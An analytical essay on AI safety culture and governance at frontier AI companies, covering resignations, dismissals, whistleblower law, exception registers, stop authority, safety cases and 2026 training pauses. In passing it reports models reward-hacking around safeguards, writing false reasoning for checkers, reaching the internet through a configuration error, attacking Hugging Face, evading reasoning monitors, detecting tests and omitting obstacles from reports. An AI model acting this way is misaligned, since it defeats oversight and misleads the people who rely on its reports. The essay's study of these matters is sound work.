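### David Robinson and the twelve launches

David Robinson says he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 frontier model launches. He resigned around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years, and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

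Robinson, who was not a programmer, had the job of explaining to outsiders what the engineers knew about a model and its risks, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He joined in 2023 sceptical of both the grandest hopes and the worst fears about AI, but by the time he left he could no longer rule out that the people predicting catastrophe were right.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thought its culture began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they came up. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* adds that he wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. He did not base his case on a claim that OpenAI had broken the framework he drafted.

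David Robinson said in a National Public Radio interview that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that systems that act in the world needed far more rigour than models had needed even a few months earlier (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI's releases can become less safe even if it tests each model as carefully as the last, because the models become more dangerous. A reviewer who checked only whether the latest launch had followed the usual procedure would miss the added risk.

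Robinson proposes redundant safety checks like those in aviation, where a mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box but other checks keep the mistake from causing a crash. He told his interviewer that AI companies don't yet have such a system and that government could require one. In the passages of his essay that thezvi reproduces, he writes that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns. He also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems.

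Achiam, who had worked with Robinson, called the core of this critique "substantial and correct". Mowshowitz agreed that the culture was broken but thought that even the one Robinson wanted would be inadequate for systems smarter than people. Others questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from China, mentions readers who wanted every such essay to disclose how much company stock its author held and had sold. The request is fair, but disclosure wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had enough safeguards.

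Robinson's claim that culture matters more than rules is harder to assess. There is some evidence for it if even the person who drafted the rules couldn't make the launches careful enough. But his framework set no minimum testing period and let the company's leaders accept whatever risk remained, so stricter rules might have slowed the launches he blames on culture. He could reply that a company with that culture would never have adopted stricter rules, or would have found a way around them. His experience at OpenAI fits both explanations.

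He had also considered staying. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have fought for deeper change from inside, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible. In Hirschman's terms, he left because voice was too slow. Someone else now has to write the safety report on the next launch, and that person may have less standing to insist on including unwelcome statements.

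OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the essay appeared. Its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), so the essay caused neither. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it was demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. That is closer to what Robinson had asked for, but the company had promised in August to rewrite its safety rules, so it is uncertain whether he influenced the change.

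### Three dismissals and unclear rules about outside contact

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the time Robinson resigned. A week later, they gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni had worked on evaluations and on commitments across companies to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out.

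OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on access to sensitive information. According to 爱范儿, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they handled such information outside established procedures and damaged the trust the work depends on. The company did not publicly say what the information was. Achiam did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he argued that whether dismissal was justified depended greatly on the kind of information.

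The researchers explained each case differently. Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during an unprecedented investigation, in which close contact with outsiders was essential. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

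All three denied leaking material for an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had damaged their own work. They said nobody at OpenAI had ever spoken to them about a rumour about a memo to the board.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suspects that OpenAI's stated reasons for dismissing the three employees were a pretext. He points out that the reasons they reported were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings at two o'clock. He adds that the Wall Street Journal later traced the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a single investigation could find three different breaches and lead to three dismissals at the same time. A company may also have legal reasons not to publish what it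 found. But as long as OpenAI keeps the details secret, its staff can't learn from the case what they must avoid.

That matters for safety norms because staff find out whether a standard has slipped partly by talking to outsiders. Suppose the reviewer wants to ask an expert at METR whether four days is enough for a minor upgrade. A clear rule might let her discuss testing methods but not the results for an unreleased model, and she could then ask her question safely. If she has to guess what is allowed, even a small chance of being fired may keep her quiet. Staff could then stop consulting outside experts even though no policy had changed. An unclear rule is bad for the company too, since someone who did leak secrets can claim to have misunderstood it.

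Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and not to make its models harder to monitor. The dismissals may have had a quicker effect than the letter. The three dismissed employees wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

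### The staff letter and the Axios report

A company can dismiss three researchers far more easily than several hundred. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Wang coined the term "pacing" while at OpenAI. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Infobae reports that the signers wanted the means to pause if it became necessary, but were not asking for a pause.

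The signatures let each employee see how many others shared the concern, which no private conversation could do. This is part of what Davis thinks a professional code provides. However, the letter didn't commit anyone to refusing anything. A reviewer could have signed it in July and approved a four-day test in August without contradicting herself. The letter's demand was also mild enough for Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to sign. Their signatures made it safer for staff to sign, but harder to read the letter as pressure on management.

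Several executives endorsed some form of pacing in September. The letter probably helped, because it had given them a word for it and reason to expect that their staff would approve. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation also encouraged them to endorse it, and nobody can separate the effects of the three.

On 24 November, a report in Axios suggested that many staff wanted more than that. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Infobae's account of it, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the problems had a technical solution. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, or to keep future ones for internal use.

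They gave two technical reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, even if that means getting around safeguards. Researchers had also relied on reading models' written reasoning, but the newest systems showed less of it and sometimes gave false reasoning to satisfy the people checking. If both claims are right, the reviewer's problem is worse than a lack of time, because she would also learn less from testing each new model.

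Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports another claim, that multiple employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company could hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the employees were not named.

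With more than two dozen sources, the report reflects more than one person's grievance. It doesn't show what share of the staff agree, since the most worried people are probably the most willing to talk to a journalist. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Brian Schatz, quickly called for action, and Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. When the report appeared, neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models. If Korbak and colleagues are right that OpenAI's staff have become afraid to speak, more objections may reach the public through anonymous sources, without documents that anyone can check.

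### The objections that stay private

Nearly everything in this record comes from people who failed to get what they wanted inside their companies. A reviewer who persuades her manager to allow ten days for a review has no reason to write an essay about it, and her contract probably forbids it.

Suppose that staff raise 100 objections in a year. Managers accept 70 of them, and three of the 30 people whose objections are rejected resign publicly. Outsiders see three failures and no successes, although 70 percent of the objections succeeded. They would see the same thing if managers had accepted only ten objections and three of the other 90 people had resigned publicly. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the number of public resignations about how often objecting works.

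The public record also leaves out other failures, such as when people sign a report they dislike and never mention it, or move quietly to another team. When a company delays a model, it usually explains the decision as its own, so outsiders can't tell whether an executive was cautious from the start or a tester persuaded him. Wiblin, who is also judging from cases that became public, thinks public pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put into it, partly because companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is in the wrong. He urges staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out.

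Companies could fill part of this gap by publishing how many safety objections staff raised, how many changed a release and how long each took to answer, without naming anyone. Fewer objections could mean that staff were happier or that they had given up, so the reasons for the decisions would matter too.

### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The reviewer would probably qualify. The law protects her if she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more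 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The act also bars companies from using contracts or policies to prevent these reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover lawyers' fees.

None of this helps the reviewer much with the four-day test. She thinks the upgrade is probably safe, so she can't claim that it poses a specific danger of catastrophe, and no law required a ten-day test. If her manager took her off future reviews for being difficult, Senate Bill 53 probably wouldn't protect her. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either. Robinson's complaint about culture and Hitzig's about later advertisements could both be correct without anyone having violated it.

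Her legal position would change if the company had promised ten days of testing in its published framework. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an unexplained four-day test might be a violation, and she could report it with legal protection. Writing a norm into the framework therefore protects both the norm and the people who defend it. But the legal risk also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep specific numbers out of the framework.

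Federal protection comes mainly from securities law, which covers employees who report that a company has misled its investors. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so those rules could cover a false statement about safety in its prospectus, but not an honest statement that it had shortened its tests. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. It would still be hard to show that a gradual loss of testing time was such a danger.

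The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn of through work, and it was due to cover the AI Act from August 2026. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so the directive might protect staff who report some decisions that follow only the letter of the law. Unlike Senate Bill 53, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But most safety staff at American companies work under American employment law, and the directive would not cover reports that a company broke a custom that was never part of any EU rule.

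Staff also have sources of help other than the law. Karl Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, an anonymous service that connects worried insiders with independent experts. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes the service and Koch's campaign for frontier companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. If the reviewer's company published its policy, she could check before objecting whether it covered a shortened test, and so could the next person hired for her job.

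## Company rules that stop single releases from lowering the standard

So far, the ten-day test has stayed in place only if the reviewer noticed that it was being weakened, objected, and accepted the consequences of objecting. A company can relieve her of some of this work by writing rules for every release before anyone has a deadline. The spaceflight and nuclear power industries have tried most of the rules described here, and some worked less well than their designers hoped.

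### A fixed baseline and a running total

At the start of each year, a company's board can limit how much risk that year's releases may add in total, measured from a fixed baseline such as the models and safeguards in use on 1 January. Staff estimate the risk each release adds, and someone outside the product teams keeps the running total. If a release would push the total over the limit, the company has to wait or first reduce risk somewhere else.

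In the earlier example, skipping six days of tests added 0.5 points of expected harm for a minor upgrade and 5 points for a major model. Suppose the board allows 4 points a year for skipped tests. One major model released without those six days of tests would exceed the limit. Eight minor upgrades released the same way would use it up, and the company would have to refuse a ninth, even though the ninth is no more dangerous than the first. The company could make room for it by finishing the tests on earlier upgrades.

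The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a rule of this kind since 1998. When a reactor's owner wants to change something its licence covers, the NRC uses Regulatory Guide 1.174 to assess how much the change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. It would not normally consider an increase of more than 1 in 100,000. It considers an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total risk is below about 1 in 10,000. Smaller increases usually pass without calculating the plant's total risk, but the NRC asks owners to track the combined effect of their changes. Otherwise an owner could make a hundred changes that each add just under 1 in a million, raising the total by nearly 1 in 10,000.

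Reactor engineers can do this calculation because they have decades of failure records for pumps and valves. An AI company has no comparable records, so a manager who wants to launch can argue an estimate down from 5 points to 2 without anyone being able to prove the lower figure wrong.

The companies also haven't published a limit on the total risk from their releases. Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of twelve companies stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* even notes that the company's other framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

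A cruder measure might therefore work better. A company can count the days of testing it has skipped, or the models it is selling with unfinished tests, without estimating risk.

### Exceptions that expire

The reviewer's company would get that count from a register of exceptions. Each entry would give the rule, the release, the missing tests, the reason, and the date the permission ends. The person responsible for the testing standard would grant exceptions, and the manager with the deadline could only ask for them. The company would also set a limit in advance, perhaps three exceptions to one rule in a year. Once it reached that limit, it would have to either change the rule openly or stop granting exceptions.

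NASA's experience shows why the permissions should expire. When NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the shuttle programme listed 4,222 parts in its most critical categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. NASA had recorded all these waivers, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than a third had gone ten years without a review.

Expiry dates can also become a formality if someone renews every exception on the day it runs out. Before the Challenger accident, the booster manager had to waive his launch constraint separately for each flight, and he did so six times in a row. A renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as results from the tests the company skipped the first time.

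A strict register also gives managers a reason to keep releases out of it. If minor upgrades need no exception, managers will describe more upgrades as minor. Someone could check the register against the testing calendar every month and ask about any release that had four days of testing and no entry.

### Written answers to objections

The NRC lets any employee file a "differing professional opinion". The employee describes the disputed decision, explains the disagreement, and says what could happen if the agency gets it wrong. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the case, and managers choose one member from names the employee suggests. The panel advises the head of the office concerned, who decides in writing. The employee can then appeal to one of the agency's most senior officials.

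A quicker procedure also covers documents still in draft. An employee who won't agree to a draft writes down why, and managers must respond in writing before issuing the document. The objection and the response stay with the document.

Michael Peck, a former senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the full procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand the shaking. The agency rejected his argument and, in 2014, his appeal, and the plant kept operating throughout.

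Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success but waited much longer for it. In the early 1990s, he began warning about cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators. In 2001, members of the agency's advisory committee found merit in several of his concerns, and the NRC added them to its research plans.

In both cases, the procedure made managers answer the objection with reasons that other people could read, but neither case shows that it often changes decisions. An employee who files an objection still works for the organisation that rejects it, and the procedure alone can't stop colleagues from treating her as a nuisance.

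Timing is a bigger problem for an AI company, because a panel that takes months would answer the reviewer long after customers had the upgrade. Her company could set a two-week deadline and add a rule that nobody may cite an exception as a precedent until someone has answered the objection to it. The answer would still come too late to affect this release, but the company would have it before the next one.

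Some AI companies have channels for reporting breaches of their policies. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 percent for its "speak-up culture", because staff can anonymously report possible breaches and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI got 25 percent. But no policy requires ten days, so the reviewer would be disagreeing with a judgement rather than reporting a breach, and these channels give her no right to a reasoned reply.

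### A safety office outside the product line

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the investigation board concluded that the people responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget should not also control its technical standards. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would set the standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that each shuttle was ready to fly.

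NASA began setting up such an authority under its chief engineer in 2004. In 2006 it reorganised the system to run through the directors of its field centres. The authority remained separate from the shuttle's programme managers but was less centralised than the board had proposed.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objection in the launch paperwork but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

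One safe flight is weak evidence of who was right. But the man who made the decision knew who disagreed with him and why, unlike the director of Marshall on the morning of the Challenger launch.

In February 2009, after a review that lasted nearly 14 hours, NASA managers agreed with those who doubted that the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. A valve in the hydrogen system had broken on the previous flight, and engineers could not yet say how dangerous another broken valve would be. Discovery flew in March, after more tests and analysis. But an independent office can make the same mistake as everyone else. On the first flight after the Columbia accident, in 2005, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off a part of the fuel tank that NASA had decided to leave unchanged.

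AI companies' frameworks score poorly on having an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies zero, and Anthropic scored highest, with 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer helps decide on releases and oversees the policy that governs them, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the job was to make the decisions or to challenge them.

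Internal audit was almost as rare. Internal auditors check whether a company's procedures work as intended, and they do not report to the people who run those procedures. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero. Microsoft scored highest but received only 50 percent, because its framework mentions independent internal audit but leaves unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or just the paperwork.

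A separate reporting line would protect the reviewer because the executive who wants the upgrade out next week would not decide on her promotion. But she would also work less closely with the engineers who know the model best, so she might find out about problems later.

### Who can stop a release

The NASA officials could object to the launch but had no authority to stop it. Stop authority lets a person halt work without first persuading anyone else. The company has to agree in advance on what triggers a halt, and it needs a rule for restarting work, or the halt will end at the next meeting.

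OpenAI has a rule of this kind for research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect what a model does while it is training or using tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

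This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's launch constraint was supposed to do. In November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI also described a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person still has to give that order, and if the time limits from August still apply, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour before anyone was obliged to give it.

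OpenAI has published nothing as firm for releases. Its advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive can decide without it. No company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored above 50 percent on committing to halt when safeguards prove insufficient. Several frameworks say only that the company "may" stop.

Stopping a release also does nothing about a model that staff are already using. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of GovAI said in September 2026 that models inside the companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not have represented how the models were used. He did not tie this to a particular case, but if he is right, a company could delay a launch for months while its own staff used a less protected version every day.

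The authority to stop a release can also fail through disuse. If nobody has used it for two years, the first person who does will seem to be accusing colleagues of something. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills in its framework, and a company could include a mock halt in its own drills. It could also require any executive who overrules a halt to write down the reasons and sign them, since otherwise a phone call may be enough to overrule one.

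### Safety cases

While a stop rule relies on someone noticing a reason to stop, a safety case requires the people who want to release the model to show that it is safe enough. They state a claim, such as "this upgrade will not help an amateur make a biological weapon", and break it into smaller claims with evidence for each. People who did not write the case then look for gaps. If they accept it, they say what it covers and which changes would make it invalid.

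A safety case for the four-day upgrade would have to include the claim that a skilled attacker can't easily get past the safeguards. The evidence would be automated tests and last year's manual attacks on the previous version. The reviewer could point to the missing evidence without predicting what the other six days of tests would find. Before the Challenger launch, a safety case would have required the managers to show that the O-rings would seal in the cold.

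A safety case can miss serious dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. More than 40 percent of the hazards it listed were still unresolved. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

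An AI company could easily lower its safety standard after a few years of harmless releases. The reviewers of a safety case need enough time to examine it and a real chance to reject it. If a company has never rejected one, an outsider can't tell whether its models are excellent or its review is weak.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines cover training, so they wouldn't clearly require a safety case for a modest upgrade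 to a product already on sale.

### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit against 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

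Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

That comparison is the most useful result, since it measures AI companies against practices already available rather than against an industry with decades of practice. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the best available practices combined would score 75. Most companies described fairly well how they decide whether to proceed, but did much worse at describing who can challenge that decision. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without any new science, so these low scores are harder to excuse than the low scores for measuring risk.

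The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues read documents and did not observe practice. A company could score well while breaking its promises, and a short policy would score badly even if the company's procedures were good. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its tests despite a commitment to share such results. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, but readers may want to discount that ranking.

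The paper now mentions Anthropic's February 2026 policy but does not rescore the company. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for the May 2025 version, which still had the general pledge to pause.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see how standards changed. In February 2025, xAI mostly wrote that it "would" take certain actions, but by August it wrote that it "may" take them. For example, it first promised to notify law enforcement immediately and later said only that it might. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, but in its revision it replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". Neither company published a reason for these changes. Keeping a log of changes would take almost no effort, and Anthropic already does so.

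Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how binding each sentence of OpenAI's framework is. They used a scale from sociology on which a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. A demand is something people can't work around. They concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of the risks researchers have identified and demands no tests. It also allows the chief executive to skip the tests or reject the safety group's advice.

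Their description of the chief executive's discretion is accurate, and for staff it is the most important point. But they define a demand so strictly that probably no company policy could qualify as one. They observe that the framework is materially just a PDF file, but that is equally true of even the strictest policy. Their result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's framework is weaker than its competitors'. They also write that the chief executive co-leads the board committee meant to oversee him, although OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that he was leaving it.

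A document can still bind people if someone else enforces it. The study's scale is more useful for showing who would have to enforce it. At OpenAI, only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision, so a tester who wants a rule to hold needs the board to hear when the chief executive sets it aside.

### What held up OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed its most capable models several times in 2026. This might suggest that its rules worked better than these studies imply, though each delay could have come from an incident or outside pressure instead of a rule written beforehand.

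| Decision | Earlier rule | Incident | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause announced in August | Partly | Yes | Some |
| Training pause in September | None that is public | Yes | Growing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back in September | An unpublished standard | Indirectly | Strong |
| Requirements described in November | Partly | Yes | Strong |

In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause, the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The second reason comes from the framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

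That rule seems to have had an effect. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and then extended its strictest monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company said this caused significant costs and delays. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have done as much without the incident, because most of the work went into fixing weaknesses the incident had exposed.

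The cause of the 11-day pause in September is clearer. A model in training had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its most capable models off from the internet before it resumed training them. OpenAI had tightened its controls only weeks earlier, so either the new controls missed this weakness or engineers had not yet applied them everywhere.

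The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the four, because OpenAI made it before the model reached any customers. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. There is no report that it had crossed a new threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The "bar" it failed to meet was apparently a standard that OpenAI's staff applied but the public couldn't read.

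Outside pressure was also at its height. OpenAI announced the delay a week after it had paused training and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The researchers' concerns might have had less effect in a quiet month, though nobody outside the company can test that. This doesn't mean the concerns were a pretext.

On 17 November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which raises the question of whether the company kept to the same standard. According to the model's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well on most alignment tests as the model already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem with how that model told users what it had done.

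GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, argues that similar scores on the alignment tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and restricted access to the model's cyber abilities. GPT-6.2 may well be an improvement on GPT-6.1. But the comparisons he quotes use GPT-6 as the baseline, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-6.2 would have passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed. Anyone could have checked this if OpenAI had published its standard in September.

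The day after that release, OpenAI described its requirements for the whole life of a model, from isolated training environments to monitoring after launch. According to IT之家, OpenAI is demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, including safety cases, and expects the new measures to slow releases. OpenAI had promised new rules in August, so they were not simply a response to November's headlines. That month, though, California sued the company over what the state called a loss of control, and OpenAI named four outside evaluators, partly to honour a White House agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

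The new requirements did not stop all releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI began offering another model in ChatGPT on 23 November. That release does not mean the requirements failed, because a safety case is supposed to let safe models through. A better test will be whether OpenAI delays a release because of a gap in its safety case in a month with no incident or lawsuit.

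Most of these delays followed something alarming, but the reviewer's upgrade alarms nobody. Whatever made OpenAI stop in 2026 would therefore probably not protect the ten-day test, so a rule has to apply to routine releases as well.

### The four-day request in two companies

In a company without these rules, the product manager asks the reviewer on day four whether she is happy to sign. She is fairly happy, so she signs and notes the missing tests in her report. The upgrade goes out that afternoon. Nobody finishes the tests, because the testers have moved on to the next model, and nobody knows how many times the company has allowed shortened testing that year. When a manager later plans only four days of testing for a major new model, the reviewer has only her old report and her memory to support an objection.

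At the other company, ten days is a written rule, so the product manager has to apply for an exception. On the form, he or she must state which tests are missing and why this upgrade can do without them for now, and can't give the rival's launch as a reason. The reviewer adds that the capability tests found no meaningful gain and that experts have not yet tried to break the safeguards by hand. She also objects to making such exceptions routine.

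The head of testing standards, who doesn't report to the product division, reads the form the next morning. The register shows two earlier exceptions that year. He approves this one for a single upgrade, provided the missing tests start at once. If testers haven't finished them in two weeks, the permission ends and the company withdraws the upgrade. The release goes out on day five. If releasing it six days early was worth 2 points, the extra day loses about a third of a point.

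Because this is the third exception, the company has to review the rule. It eventually runs the tests it skipped on all three upgrades and finds no problems, but this proves little, because even if one upgrade in 20 had a serious flaw, three in a row would be clean about 86 percent of the time. The head of standards answers the reviewer's objection in writing. Major models will still get ten days of testing before release, but as a trial, minor upgrades will get four, with the remaining tests done after release. He will review the results once there are 50.

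The head of standards might still approve everything, or a manager might call a major model a minor upgrade to get it into the trial. The forms would also annoy people, and in a small company the same person might have to fill them in and approve them.

When someone schedules only four days of testing for the next major model, the reviewer doesn't have to be the first to object. The short test would add 5 points to the account, which has a yearly limit of 4, so the head of standards turns it down. The chief executive can still overrule him, but he must sign a page listing the missing tests and his reasons, and the board gets it before the launch.

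## Agreements and laws that hold several companies to one standard

The chief executive may have a good reason to sign that page. If every rival releases its major models after four days of testing, a company that tests for ten gives up six days of sales on each model, and its board probably won't accept that indefinitely. The company could end up dropping the ten-day test even if its staff recorded every exception perfectly.

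### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to keep a ten-day test for major models or cut it to four days. The table gives the points one company gets, counting its profit and whatever else it cares about.

| | Rival keeps ten days | Rival cuts to four |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps ten days | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts to four | 3 | 2 |

The company does best to keep the test if its rival keeps it, and to cut it if its rival cuts. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers to keep the standard if it is confident enough that the other will. Let *r* be the chance that the rival keeps the test. Keeping it is then worth 4*r* on average, and cutting it is worth 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*). Keeping pays when

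4*r* > 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 2/3.

That level of confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If the standard holds only when all four of a company's rivals keep it, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that it holds is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent.

Suppose that a company that cuts alone gets 5 points instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the customers. Cutting is then worth 3*r* + 2, which is more than 4*r* however trustworthy the rival is. Both companies therefore cut and get 2 points each, although both would prefer 4, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

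Companies in the first game need trustworthy information. If each can show the other that it still tests for ten days, neither has a reason to cut testing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would cut testing even if it were certain that its rival would not, so someone has to penalise companies that cut. A penalty of more than 2 points would make keeping the test the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half the companies that cut, the penalty would have to be more than 4 points.

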